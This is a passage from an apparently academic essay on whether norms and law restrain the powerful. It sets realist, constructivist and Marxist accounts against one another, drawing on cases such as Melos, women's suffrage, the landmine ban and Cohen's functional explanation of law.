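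Few people consistently hold the strong version of the realist case. The envoys at Melos come close, as does Mearsheimer in his stricter statements. In an exchange with Wohlforth, Legro and Moravcsik suggested that arguments, rather than people, are realist or not. On their account, a scholar who explains most of a case by power and the rest by belief has shown how much of the case realism can explain.

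### Why the strong explain themselves

If norms do nothing, it is unclear why powerful people put effort into justifying themselves. The British historian and former diplomat E. H. Carr thought that most of them meant what they said. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939) he argued that the supposedly universal principles of international politics were "the unconscious reflections of national policy". After the First World War, Britain and France had territory and influence they wished to keep, and their statesmen described peace and respect for treaties as the common interest of mankind. Germans who wanted the treaties changed saw this as a defence of the winners' gains. The same suspicion applies to a landowner who says that secure property benefits everyone.

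Carr applied this to free trade too, which he saw as the doctrine of the economically strongest state. Rosenberg objects that British manufacturers had developed the doctrine for their own purposes, at home and in foreign markets, before the state adopted it. That weakens the idea that free trade was a device of foreign policy, but it still traces the doctrine to the manufacturers' interests. Carr did not think realism was enough, because it gives people no goal to act for. Walt says that Carr's book "is not a realist book", though it sets out the realist critique very clearly.

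Realists have other explanations for justifications that are calculated rather than sincere. Goldsmith and Posner treat much of this justification as cheap talk, meaning statements so easy to make that they prove nothing. A government uses the language of law because silence would mark it as an unreliable partner. Since every government has the same reason, listeners learn little. In a column on rules that the Quincy Institute republished, Walt observes that it is politer for the United States to say it is upholding the rules than to say it wants to preserve its primacy forever.

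A justification can also divide opponents. In 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, in the name of national self-determination, a principle the victors of 1918 had proclaimed. That made it harder for British politicians to argue for war. But this answer gives up the strong version of the realist case, as does the view that legitimacy disguises power.

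Mearsheimer faces a harder version of the puzzle, because states also spend money and effort on institutions that he thinks hardly matter. According to Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, he explains this by saying that hostility to realism blinds American policymakers. They find such a collective delusion hard to reconcile with realist theory's dominant role in policy discussions. His explanation also fits poorly with his own assumption that states think strategically.

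The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made the main argument on the other side, which he called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Someone who argues in public has to appeal to a principle, even if he cares only about his own advantage. His audience will see through a principle that matches his interest exactly, so he has to choose one that doesn't fully serve him. Rich men who want to keep the poor from voting, for example, might propose a literacy test instead of a property test, and so admit some poor people who can read and exclude some rich ones who can't. A speaker also finds it awkward to drop a principle he has stated when it stops suiting him, because his opponents will quote it back at him.

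Hitler's case both supports the realist argument and shows its limits. In March 1939 he occupied Prague, which self-determination could not justify, and by the end of the month Britain had guaranteed Poland's independence. A realist would say Britain was responding to Germany's growing strength. But the Sudetenland had contained Czechoslovakia's border fortifications, so its transfer to Germany had arguably shifted the military balance at least as much, and Britain had agreed to it. The loss of his justification probably helped turn Britain against Hitler, but it did not stop him.

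Elster's mechanism works only if an audience hears the argument and can penalize the speaker for inconsistency. The Melian magistrates did not let the Athenian envoys speak before the people, and the envoys supposed that the magistrates feared they would win over the crowd. With no crowd present, the Athenians could drop the speeches about justice. A vague enough principle also weakens the mechanism, since the speaker can reinterpret it when his interests change.

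### Rule by strength in 2025 and 2026

Realists have lately written as if events had confirmed them. Mearsheimer, in *War and International Politics* (2025), writes that security competition among China, Russia and the United States "is back with a vengeance". At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney (2026), quoted the Athenian line about the strong and the weak. He complained that people now present it as inevitable, and warned that complying will not make countries safe. He also said that "we knew the story of the international rules-based order was partially false", because the strongest would exempt themselves (Berry and Shelton, *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'*, 2026). Carr could have used the remark as an example, although Carney was calling for resistance.

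*The Predatory Hegemon* (Walt, 2026) gives the fullest realist account of the change. Walt defines a predatory hegemon as one that tries to gain more than the other side from every dealing, with allies as well as rivals, and distrusts any norm that might limit this. He applies the term to the United States under Donald Trump and cites the threats to annex Greenland, the use of military protection to extract economic concessions, and a 40 percent tariff on Brazil that failed to win a pardon for its former president. Trump has been more careful with China, whose economy rivals America's, and suspended his trade war with it. This difference in treatment fits the Athenian envoys' argument at Melos that questions of justice arise only between equals in power.

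Yet Walt condemns the policy for realist reasons. He argues that exploiting American leverage too openly destroys it. Earlier presidents who treated weaker states with respect and mostly kept to common rules found those states easier to lead, whereas governments now look for other partners. After Trump raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50 percent in August 2025, India's prime minister flew to China for a summit with the Chinese and Russian leaders. Carney wants to double Canada's exports to countries other than the United States within a decade. On this argument, a strong state benefits from respecting rules even if nobody believes in them.

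The episode is also a problem for theorists who explain states' conduct by the distribution of power. Walt thinks predation is the wrong policy for a world of several great powers, and he attributes it to Trump's own outlook. In the first term, he writes, experienced advisers such as the defence secretary James Mattis held Trump back, and in the second Trump chose appointees for their personal loyalty. American power changed much less between the two terms than American conduct did. Weber would have looked first at the change in staff. Mearsheimer accepts that his theory leaves out domestic politics, which he thinks seldom matters much. The earlier advisers were not necessarily defending a norm, however, since they may only have had a better idea of where American interests lay.

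Walt's case for restraint depends on other states having alternatives. India could turn to Beijing and Moscow, and Canada could look for buyers in Asia. His argument gives a stronger state no reason to hold back when the weaker one has no other partner and nothing the stronger one needs.

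## The constructivist case that norms shape what states want

Mearsheimer's theory assumes that states already want to survive and stay ahead of their rivals. Constructivists ask where such wants come from. Their school took its name in 1989 and grew quickly after the Cold War ended in a way that, according to two of its founders, no scholar in the field had foreseen, themselves included (Finnemore and Wendt 2024, *When "Old" Constructivism Was New*). Constructivists hold that a state's interests depend partly on people's shared ideas about who they are and how someone like them ought to behave, and not only on its material position. If that is right, a norm can affect whether a ruler wants to seize land at all, as well as the penalties for seizing it.

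### Friends with missiles

*Constructing International Politics* (Wendt 1995), a reply to Mearsheimer, accepts all five of Mearsheimer's assumptions but denies that states' uncertainty about one another must lead to rivalry. Wendt writes that he cannot be certain of walking safely to class either, but a possible danger may still be very unlikely.

In Wendt's best-known example, five North Korean nuclear weapons threaten the United States more than 500 British ones, because the British are America's friends and the North Koreans are not. He concluded that weapons affect conduct only through how people on both sides understand their relationship.

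Wendt calls this effect constitutive, to distinguish it from an ordinary cause. The rules of chess make a piece of wood a bishop, rather than causing it to behave like one. He thinks shared understandings make states enemies in the same way, and that these understandings can change. Two states that arm against each other confirm each other's suspicions, but if one offers reassurance, as the Soviet Union did in the late 1980s, the suspicion may fade. A realist will answer that Moscow offered reassurance because it could no longer afford the contest. Finnemore and Wendt grant that the West's growing technological lead mattered, but say it threatened Moscow only because both sides took hostility for granted.

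Realists can also explain in material terms why Washington does not fear British missiles. British submarines carry American-made missiles from a pool shared with the American navy, which gives Britain material reasons to stay friendly. The French case weakens this explanation, because France built its own missiles and left NATO's military command in 1966, yet Washington never treated the French arsenal as a danger to American cities.

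The comparison therefore shows that the number of weapons alone doesn't determine who is dangerous. It gives less support to the claim that norms restrain the strong, because friendship isn't a rule about right conduct and may itself rest on common interests. But the comparison is still relevant to property. A ruler strong enough to seize a village's land might see it as revenue he has yet to collect or as the home of his own people, and he has the same number of soldiers either way.

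Four years later, in *Social Theory of International Politics*, Wendt admitted that relations among states are a hard case for his view. Society shapes a person from birth, whereas a state's foreign policy often comes from its own domestic politics, and a few states, such as Albania and Burma, had hardly dealt with other states.

### Three reasons to obey a rule

Wendt's argument is about what states want, and it leaves open why they follow a particular rule. Hurd distinguishes three reasons: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that the rule is legitimate. These reasons lead to different behavior when enforcement lapses.

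Suppose a warden patrols a lake to enforce a limit on how many fish each boat may take. One fisherman keeps to the limit because he fears the fine. A second keeps to it because he wants fish next year and expects the other boats to hold back only while he does. A third thinks that taking more would be wrong. While the warden patrols, all three bring home the same catch. When the patrols stop, the first man goes over the limit that night. The second holds back until a buyer offers him enough to make up for a ruined lake, or until he decides to move away. The third keeps to the limit as before.

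Hurd expects the same pattern in whole societies. Where compliance rests on coercion, the authorities spend enormous sums on surveillance, and people seldom obey when unwatched. Where it rests on self-interest, people keep recalculating and stop complying as soon as they find a better option. Where people think the rules are legitimate, breaking a rule, rather than obeying it, takes thought and causes some discomfort. Beliefs about what is legitimate can also lead people to break the law. A fisherman who thinks a catch limit robs his village may defy it even if a warden is watching.

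In the sum from the first section, the frightened man responds to resistance, the calculating man to dependence and contagion, and the believer to the norm cost. Withdrawing the warden distinguishes only the frightened man from the other two. To tell the calculating man from the believer, an observer also has to wait until restraint is no longer in the calculating man's interest.

Hurd applied the three reasons to the rule that states respect one another's borders. If fear of armed resistance upheld the rule, stronger neighbours should have overrun the many borders that nobody defends or could defend. Canada, for example, could not stop an American invasion, however much it spent on its army. If self-interest upheld the rule, governments should be constantly working out whether an invasion would benefit them. Hurd thought hardly any did, and concluded that most took borders for granted. He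 offered this as a test of plausibility, and listed self-interested explanations he could not exclude, such as the argument that conquest is no longer profitable when a country's wealth lies in services.

Part of Hurd's evidence has since weakened. He wrote in 1999 that foreign ministries almost never considered rejecting the rule that states respect each other's borders. But in 2025 an American president talked of making Canada the fifty-first state and threatened to annex Greenland. It seems that one change of government can interrupt a state's habit of taking borders for granted.

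An older case is stronger evidence for the norm's influence. Hurd took it from Krasner, who had used it to argue the opposite side. The small states that bishops and abbots ruled inside the Holy Roman Empire could not have held off their larger neighbours, and Krasner remarked that they would be even more exposed without the legitimacy they drew from the empire. Hurd replied that legitimacy must then have been protecting them, since their armies could not. Most survived for a century and a half after the peace of 1648. In 1803, when French victories had left the empire helpless, the larger German princes divided nearly all the church territories among themselves under an imperial decree. The norm had protected these states for a long time, but it failed once the order that upheld it was collapsing.

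### From a campaign to a habit

A norm that states take for granted must once have been new, and somebody must have argued for it. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide a norm's development into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalization.

In the constructivist account, new norms begin with norm entrepreneurs, people who have strong views about how others should behave. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, saw the wounded after the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the Red Cross. He had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured doctors and supplies as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs need an organization to work through and words that connect their cause with something people already accept. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress until they called it mutilation and presented it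 as violence against women.

The campaign for women's suffrage went through all three stages. The first lasted more than eighty years, from the 1848 women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York, until about 1930. Campaigners founded an international association in 1904. Because polite behaviour at the time required women to stay out of politics, some refused to pay taxes, broke the windows of government buildings and went on hunger strike. It is hard to explain their actions by the power or profit they could expect. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, Australia in 1902 (though not to most Aboriginal women) and Finland, then part of the Russian empire, in 1906. The United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later, so the dominant powers did not start this norm.

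By 1930 twenty states, about a third of the total, had adopted women's suffrage. Finnemore and Sikkink treat this as the tipping point, relying on a statistical study by the sociologists Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan. Before 1930 no country had given women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home. Afterwards countries did so without such pressure, and some 48 adopted the norm in twenty years.

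Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of states accept it, but they add that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if the norm could not achieve its purpose without that state's support. The campaign to ban landmines needed countries that made landmines, so the support of Britain and France in 1997 mattered. A country can also be critical because others admire it, as they did South Africa under Nelson Mandela.

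During a norm cascade, governments that have adopted a norm use praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions or aid to press the rest to follow. Finnemore and Sikkink give three motives for yielding. Governments want the approval of other states because their own citizens compare them with foreign governments. They want to show that they belong to the group. And their leaders want to be well regarded by others and by themselves, much like Weber's fortunate man, who wants to believe he deserves his good fortune. Psychologists have found that people will say things that are plainly wrong to avoid disagreeing with a group, though Finnemore and Sikkink warn that it is hard to generalize from individuals to states.

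Switzerland shows how embarrassment can move a state that is late to adopt a norm. Swiss men rejected women's suffrage by two to one in 1959. In 1968 the government proposed to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with a reservation, since Swiss women still could not vote. Women's groups protested that the country should change its constitution instead, and in 1971 male voters approved women's suffrage by almost as large a majority. No foreign power had threatened Switzerland, but the proposal had given women who had been asking for the vote for decades a new argument, and had left the government with an awkward choice between the reservation and reform.

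Law helps to turn a widely adopted norm into an internalized one, because a written rule makes clear what counts as a violation and who should object. Professional training also helps, because it teaches people what to value, and governments hire lawyers, doctors and economists who apply those values in their work. Repetition then makes following the norm a habit. In 1990 the men of Appenzell Innerrhoden, the last Swiss canton to bar women from cantonal votes, voted again to keep the ban, and the federal court overruled them. Today election officials routinely register women to vote, even under governments that rig elections.

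That last fact is also a reason for caution, because a dictator gives up almost nothing by letting women vote in an election whose result he has already decided. The number of states that adopted the norm therefore overstates how much those states gave up to follow it. Governments also needed women, especially after two world wars in which women had kept the factories running. The case supports the claim that ideas can spread without a dominant sponsor, but it offers little evidence about whether a ruler would honour a norm that benefits people he does not need.

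### Norms that weaken and sponsors who choose

Finnemore and Sikkink warned that many norms never reach the tipping point. Later scholars have found that those that do can still lose acceptance. The political scientists Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn attributed the disappearance of norms to violations that go unpunished and so encourage more violations.

Submarine warfare fits their account. A 1936 protocol forbade submarines to sink merchant ships without first bringing the crew and passengers to safety. Germany accepted it, but German submarines soon abandoned the rule in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor. The Nuremberg judges found that Admiral Dönitz had broken the protocol, but they did not count this towards his sentence, partly because the Americans had done the same.

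States can also keep a norm while disputing its meaning. In 2002 lawyers in the American Justice Department wrote that interrogators inflicted torture only if the pain was comparable to that of organ failure or death. This definition left the ban on torture in place but removed most of what it covered. The department withdrew the memorandum when it leaked in 2004. Realists can point out that the interrogations came first and the lawyers fitted the law to them, but constructivists can reply that the government still needed a legal opinion and could not defend this one in public.

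Power also affects which norms spread. Finnemore and Sikkink note that states tend to copy countries that look successful, which helps explain why Western norms spread furthest and why almost all the early adopters of women's suffrage were Western. International bodies such as the World Bank can pressure poor states, but campaigners can only persuade powerful ones. G. John Ikenberry and Charles Kupchan argued in 1990 that the elites of weaker states absorb a dominant state's norms mainly after wars and crises, and after the dominant state has already used its strength on them. Japan gave women the vote in December 1945, two months after General MacArthur, the commander of the American occupation, told the prime minister to do so. But conquerors sometimes adopt the norms of the people they conquer, and Jon Elster gave Greece and China as examples.

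These findings support a good deal of the realist argument. If strong states often decide which norms succeed, then many norms do not originate independently of power, and those that survive may be the ones strong states can accept. The landmine ban spread although the United States refused to sign, which suggests that a norm does not need the leading power's support. But Russia, China and India also stayed out, so the states that joined had mostly given up a weapon they did not expect to need. Constructivists have conceded less about whether norms have effects independent of power.

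In 2003, Samuel Barkin proposed that scholars stop treating constructivism and realism as rivals. He argued that constructivism is a view about how social life works and does not require optimistic politics. Older realists such as Carr and Morgenthau always had room for moral ideas. A realist constructivist studies how power affects the norms that people come to hold, and how those norms then affect who has power.

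In *Realist Constructivism*, Crowley-Vigneau, Baykov and Wohlforth summarise one case that scholars have treated in this way, the American nuclear agreement with India. India had tested nuclear weapons and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. President George W. Bush accepted that India would never give up its weapons and agreed to supply it with civilian nuclear technology. Washington presented India as an exception so that the rule would still hold for everybody else. India was important enough to get an exception, but Washington took such trouble to call it one because of the norm.

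Crowley-Vigneau and colleagues (2023) also propose a way to tell which norms will last. Norms that protect individuals, such as the bans on torture and landmines, should last longer than norms about the interests of groups, which states find easier to bend to their own purposes. In 2025, however, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. All five had belonged to it for more than ten years. Most members stayed, but the states that left were those whose security interests had come to conflict with the ban, as we would expect if states follow norms only when it suits them.

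### Failed campaigns and hidden motives

Critics have long complained that constructivists study norms that succeeded, and usually norms they admire, so they are bound to find that norms matter. Suppose, for illustration, that activists start 100 campaigns, 30 persuade a third of the world's states, and 10 of those go on to persuade nearly all. A researcher who looks only at the ten will see that each spread widely after reaching a third and will conclude that a third is a tipping point, even though 20 of the 30 campaigns that reached it never persuaded nearly all states.

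Finnemore and Sikkink have a partial reply. They discuss one failure, the temperance movement, which many suffrage campaigners also organized with comparable energy but which never tipped. They suggest that norms about equality, or about bodily harm to the innocent, appeal to people across cultures in a way that a ban on drink does not. But they reached this explanation after they knew the outcomes, and one failure is a small sample. They call their figure of a third tentative and admit that nobody has a theory of why norms tip. The complaint about admired norms is less fair, because Finnemore and Sikkink say that racial superiority and the divine right of kings were once powerful norms.

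A second objection is that the argument is circular, a criticism also made of Weber's account of obedience. Finnemore and Sikkink write that slavery would have been impossible unless slaveholders and many others had believed it appropriate. *Finnemore and Sikkink*, a set of reading notes on adambrown.info, calls this "gross tautology" because the only evidence offered for the belief is slavery itself, which the belief is supposed to explain. The argument about internalization is also circular if the only evidence that states have internalized a rule is that they follow it.

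Finnemore and Sikkink try to avoid this by looking for norms in what people say, separately from what they do. The United States refused to give up its landmines in South Korea, but it kept explaining why it needed them. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that people explain themselves only when they recognise a rule they seem to be breaking. Goldsmith and Posner would call the explanations cheap talk. The method also works badly in the last stage of a norm's life cycle, because people who have fully absorbed a norm no longer discuss it. The evidence therefore disappears when the norm is supposed to be strongest.

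Hurd accepts that none of the available tests is decisive. Officials misreport their motives, and those who rush to defend an institution may do so out of fear or for profit. But he points out that realists have the same problem, since nobody has direct evidence that most obedience comes from fear or advantage either. The difficulty of proving that legitimacy motivates obedience is no reason to assume that fear or advantage does.

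Hurd's own example does not settle whether norms shape what states want. In 1994 the United Nations Security Council was considering sanctions against North Korea over its nuclear programme. Japan opposed them because they would have required it to stop Koreans living in Japan from sending money home, which brought North Korea between $600 million and $1.8 billion a year. Yet the Japanese government announced in advance that it would obey whatever the Council decided. Hurd allows that it may have believed in the rule, or may only have wanted to look like a good candidate for a permanent seat. Even in the second case belief in the rule mattered, since the promise could impress other governments only if they thought that a good member obeys the Council. The crisis eased that summer and the Council imposed no sanctions, so Japan never had to act on its promise.

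## Marx, Engels and Cohen on law as a product of economic relations

Constructivists trace what rulers want partly to shared norms, but Karl Marx traced the norms to the way a society produces its living. He came to the question through a dispute about firewood. In 1841 the provincial assembly of the Rhineland debated whether to punish peasants as thieves for gathering fallen branches in private forests, which they had long done by custom. Marx wrote about the debates the following year in the Cologne newspaper he edited. In the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), he recalled his embarrassment at having to discuss "material interests" and said that these debates were among the first things that turned him to economics. He came to think that legal relations cannot be understood on their own, because they "originate in the material conditions of life". The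 peasants needed the branches as much as before, but wood had become worth selling, so the landowners wanted the law to treat gathering it as theft.

In the preface, Marx argues that people who produce things enter relations of production, such as those between a lord and his serfs or a factory owner and his workers. These relations suit the society's tools, skills and materials, which he calls its productive forces. Together, the relations form the economic structure, or base, on which "arises a legal and political superstructure". When the productive forces outgrow the relations, the relations hold them back and an era of revolution begins. Changes in the base then transform the superstructure "sooner or later".

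### Ruling ideas

Marx and Friedrich Engels had put the claim more bluntly in the 1840s in *The German Ideology*, a manuscript they failed to get published. They held that morality and religion "no longer retain the semblance of independence" and have no history of their own, because people who change how they produce also change how they think. On their account, even a scruple is only the mental image of "very empirical fetters and limitations" on people's lives. In the sum from the first section, the norm cost would then reflect the other three costs. A man would think it wrong to seize his neighbour's field because the neighbour has friends, or because he needs the neighbour's help at harvest. This is close to the subtler form of the thesis that norms are epiphenomenal. Marx and Engels insisted that observation would bear them out, but the manuscript offers more illustrations than tests.

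In one of those illustrations, a king, a nobility and a rising middle class share control of a country, and thinkers proclaim the separation of powers an "eternal law". *The German Ideology* explains this by ownership. The class that controls the means of material production also controls the means of mental production, which in the 1840s meant presses, universities and pulpits. A class that wants to replace the old rulers has to present its own interest as everybody's, and at first the claim is partly true, since the other classes also want the old rulers gone. This does not show that workers believe the ruling ideas, and Marx and Engels wrote that the theories German philosophers argued over did not exist for the mass of workers.

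They also predicted that a ruling class's thinkers and the members who run its estates and businesses may become hostile to each other, but that if a conflict endangers the class itself, the hostility "automatically comes to nothing" and the ideas no longer seem to have any power apart from the class. On this view, a bishop might criticize landlords for years and still side with them when peasants start burning title deeds. The French Revolution gives this prediction mixed support. In August 1789, with peasants attacking manor houses across the country, the Duke of Aiguillon, one of France's richest landowners, urged the National Assembly to give up feudal dues. He seems to have acted on an idea against his class's interests, but he proposed that the peasants buy the dues out, and the rising had already made them hard to collect.

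### "In the last instance"

After Marx died in 1883, younger socialists reduced his theory to the claim that the economy explained everything. In a letter to Joseph Bloch in *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1890*, Engels wrote that he and Marx had never claimed this. He called producing what people need to live the "ultimately determining element", but said that constitutions, legal forms and religious doctrines also influence historical struggles and are often the main influence on the form they take. Only a pedant, he wrote, would claim that economic necessity alone explained why Brandenburg, of all the small north German states, became a great power, since its entanglement with Poland also mattered. Engels accepted some blame for the misunderstanding, because he and Marx had stressed the economic side against opponents who denied it.

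A month later Engels explained to Conrad Schmidt how law could have effects of its own. Once a society has professional lawyers, he argued, they try to make its law consistent, and a consistent body of law cannot reflect every economic interest faithfully. He added that a legal code is rarely the blunt expression of one class's domination, because that would offend people's "conception of justice". The historian E. P. Thompson later used a similar idea to argue against other Marxists. Engels described legal development as a cycle in which lawyers remove contradictions from the law and economic pressure creates new ones. Great Nicobar fits this description quite well. The Indian state extended its protection of tribal land as a matter of general principle, and the protection came under pressure when the land became valuable.

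Engels's example was inheritance. English law let a man leave his property to anyone, while French law reserved most of it for his children. Engels doubted that anyone could trace every detail of this difference to economic causes, and he thought it had a considerable effect on who owned what. Under Napoleon's civil code, a father of three or more could dispose freely of only a quarter of his estate, and his children shared the rest equally. Suppose a farmer has 60 hectares, four children and no other property. In England he can leave the whole farm to his eldest son. In France each child must get at least 11.25 hectares, so the eldest can receive at most 26.25. If the eldest also has four children and favours one as far as the law allows, that grandchild gets about 11.5 hectares, while the English grandchild may still have 60.

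This example makes it hard to say in what sense the economy comes first. Small peasant ownership was basic to the economy of nineteenth-century France, and the inheritance rule had helped to produce it. Engels called the relation an interaction of "two unequal forces", with the economic one much stronger, but he gave no way to measure either.

Ron Tabor, a hostile critic, argues in *The Dialectics of Ambiguity* that Marxism "wants to have it both ways" by claiming that the base and the superstructure influence each other and yet that the base "ultimately" decides. The objection has some force. If a law goes against economic interests for fifty years, a defender can always say that the base will decide in the end. Engels made the problem worse in *The "economic conditions"*, a letter of 1894, by counting as economic both the whole technique of production and transport and the remnants of earlier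 economic stages that survive through tradition. If the survival of a tradition counts as an economic condition, it is difficult to think of a case in which tradition outweighs economic conditions.

Engels made a more definite claim in the letter to Schmidt. He wrote that in any great nation of his day, a state that opposes economic development "will go to pieces in the long run". That could be shown to be false, at least if someone specified how long the run is. It also leaves a good deal of room for law to protect people. If economic pressure takes two centuries to abolish a property rule, the owners who live under it can reasonably treat it as permanent.

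### The legality problem

A remark in the preface also creates a logical difficulty for the theory. Marx writes there that "property relations" is merely the legal expression for relations of production. But if relations of production are property relations, and property is a legal notion, then the base already contains part of the superstructure, and the claim that law arises from the base is nearly circular.

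Wolff (2011) reports in *Gerald Allan Cohen*, a memoir of the Canadian philosopher, that the Oxford political theorist John Plamenatz pressed this objection. Plamenatz pointed out that a proletarian is someone who has the right to sell his labour, which a serf or a slave lacks. Anyone who describes the difference between them is therefore using the language of rights.

Cohen agreed that the theory needs a description of the base that does not mention law. He sketched one in a 1970 paper and developed it in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He proposed that every property right has a matching power, meaning something a person is able to do whether or not anyone permits it. The right to use a field matches the ability to use it, and the right to keep others out matches the ability to keep them out. The positions of serfs and workers can also be described by what they can do and what happens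 to them if they try something else. A serf who leaves his lord's land can expect the lord's men to bring him back, while a worker who leaves a factory can look for another employer, though he may starve if nobody hires him.

Rights and powers usually go together, so only an unusual case shows the difference. Suppose a woman holds the registered title to a warehouse that forty armed men have occupied. She cannot remove them, and the police will not try.

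| | Her right | Her power | The men's right | The men's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the warehouse | yes | no | no | yes |
| Keep others out | yes | no | no | yes |
| Sell it | yes | only very cheaply | no | only informally |

On Cohen's account, the men's control of the warehouse is part of the economic base, whoever the land register lists as its owner. If they hire workers there and keep the profits, a Marxist would count them as the capitalists.

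The men would still gain a great deal from a title. Without one, they need to keep guards at the door, no bank will accept the building as security, and a buyer will pay less because he would need guards too. If they had a title, the courts and the police would do most of the guards' work at public expense. Cohen thought that owners' rights in general exist because powers backed by law are more secure and easier to use.

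English law used to turn occupation into ownership fairly directly. In 2002 the House of Lords held that a Berkshire farming family, the Grahams, had acquired valuable land from a property company, J. A. Pye, by using it as their own for more than twelve years. The European Court of Human Rights later accepted the old rule, but Parliament had already changed it for registered land. Under the Land Registration Act 2002 the registrar must warn an owner before an occupier can take over the title, and the owner can usually prevent it. *Taxonomies of Squatting* argues that these changes led to a legal order with "a wholly negative view" of squatting. A follower of Cohen could explain the reform by saying that a modern land market needs a register buyers can trust. But public anger at squatters was rising at the same time, and the case gives no way to separate the two explanations.

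Most owners are in the opposite position from the woman with the warehouse, because their power depends on their right. A landlord who lives abroad can keep strangers out of his flat only because neighbours and police officers act on his title. Cohen could accept this, because he needed a definition of power that does not mention rights, and a power that fits the definition may still be partly caused by rights.

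Some critics doubt that anyone can describe economic powers without referring to norms. A landlord's tenants, for example, may pay the rent mainly because they think they owe it. We can still describe his ability to collect rent without mentioning any norm, so Cohen's definition still holds. But that ability consists largely of other people's belief that he is entitled to the money. Cohen is therefore closer to Weber on this point than his vocabulary suggests, and the powers that make up his base include more than what this report calls material power.

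### Explaining a law by its effects

If law helps to create the powers in the base, Cohen has to say why the base still explains the law. His answer was functional explanation, which explains something by what it does. A Left Voice article critical of Cohen quotes his rough definition, in which what is explained gets its character from "its effect on what explains it". In Wolff's summary, the superstructure exists because its function is to protect economic power.

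Taken literally, this looks like a mistake, because a law passed in 1850 cannot owe its existence to something that happened in 1860. Cohen agreed that effects cannot explain their own causes. The explanation relies instead on a fact that held before anyone passed the law, namely that such a law would have a certain effect. It has this form:

1. Given the economic relations R, a law of type L would make R more stable.
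2. Whenever a statement like the first is true, a law of type L comes into force.
3. So a law of type L comes into force.

The first line can be true while no such law exists, just as sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in tea. The second line is a generalisation about societies, and the explanation depends mostly on it. A critic can try to refute a functional explanation of a particular law by looking for societies where the law would have had the same effect but never appeared.

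Law as Cohen understood it is like the governor on a steam engine, not Huxley's steam whistle. A governor is a pair of spinning weights that closes the steam valve when the engine runs too fast. The engine drives the governor, the governor controls the engine, and engineers fitted it because it would have that effect. On Cohen's reading, law likewise arises from economic relations and affects them. It must affect them, because what it does for them explains why it exists. Cohen's Marxism is therefore incompatible with the view that law is epiphenomenal. It also implies that a rule will not last indefinitely once it stops supporting the economic relations around it.

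An English law on apprenticeship shows how slowly this can happen. A statute of 1563 required people to serve seven years before they could practise many trades. By the eighteenth century many employers were hiring workers who had not done so, and judges were reading the statute narrowly. Skilled workers petitioned Parliament to enforce it, but in 1814 Parliament repealed the apprenticeship clauses instead. Employers had the power to hire whom they liked well before they had a clear right to, as Cohen's theory predicts. But the old rule lasted two and a half centuries, and workers could appeal to it until the repeal.

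### Who fits the governor?

Engineers deliberately design governors to regulate engines, and Jon Elster asked what process does the same job for laws. According to Wolff, he objected that functional explanation treats history as if it had a goal, or as if some outside agency ensured progress. He accepted such explanations in biology because natural selection supplies the process. For example, birds with light, hollow bones fly better and leave more descendants. He thought that social life has no general equivalent, and that without one a law's benefits may be accidental.

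Britain's Ten Hours Act of 1847, which limited the working day of women and young people in textile mills, shows the risk of explaining a law by the class it benefits. The Act arguably helped mill owners as a class by preventing them from wearing out their workforce, but most of them opposed it. Workers had campaigned for it for years, and many landowners in Parliament had a grudge against the manufacturers, who had just won the repeal of the tariffs on imported grain. Andrew Levine and Erik Wright raised a related difficulty about collective action. Even when a whole class would gain from a change, each member may prefer to leave it to the others to bring it about.

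Cohen replied that Darwin had used functional explanation without supposing that nature has purposes. He also argued that people can have good reason to accept such an explanation before they know the mechanism behind it. Naturalists before Darwin saw how well a bird's body suited it to flight and rightly refused to call this a coincidence, though most attributed it to God. In society the mechanism might vary: legislators may pass a useful law deliberately, or countries with harmful laws may lose out to their rivals. Cohen therefore rejected Elster's proposal that Marxists give up functional explanation and rely on game theory, which explains outcomes by the choices of individuals who respond to one another.

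The natural way to test his reply is to compare countries. Prussia restricted children's factory work in 1839 and France in 1841, though neither had Britain's quarrel over grain. That suggests that something about factory production encouraged such laws whatever the local politics were. But British legislation on child labour was already well known abroad, and the record would look much the same if governments had copied one another, as constructivists would expect.

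While writing the book, Cohen felt sure that Marx's theory of history was true, but afterwards, according to Wolff, he no longer knew how to tell whether it was. He came to think that Marxists had neglected people's need to identify with a particular group, which made them too dismissive of religion and nationalism. Alan Ryan went further in *Can Marxism be rescued?* (London Review of Books), writing that Cohen had come to agree with Elster that functional explanations of social change are indefensible.

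How secure property owners are depends largely on which process is at work. If legislators protect property because they and their friends own it, the protection is only as secure as their hold on the legislature. If countries that rob property owners lose trade, loans and wars to countries that do not, property law could survive rulers who have no personal interest in it. But this selection requires rival countries, and a ruler without rivals could keep a bad law for as long as he liked.

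## Hegemony and the partial independence of law

Cohen explained a law by what it does for economic relations. His account does not explain why people who own nothing, and who far outnumber the owners, put up with those relations. Marxists had a practical reason to ask this after 1917, because revolution had succeeded in Russia and failed in the industrial West, where Marx's theory had led them to expect it.

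Antonio Gramsci, who led the Italian Communist Party until Mussolini's police arrested him in 1926, worked on this question in prison. He thought Russian revolutionaries had needed only to seize the state, because few other institutions supported it. In the West, in his view, schools, churches, newspapers and clubs stood behind the state like lines of trenches, and teachers, priests and journalists taught people to see the existing order as natural. Gramsci called this kind of rule hegemony. It rests on consent, with force held in reserve for people who refuse to consent.

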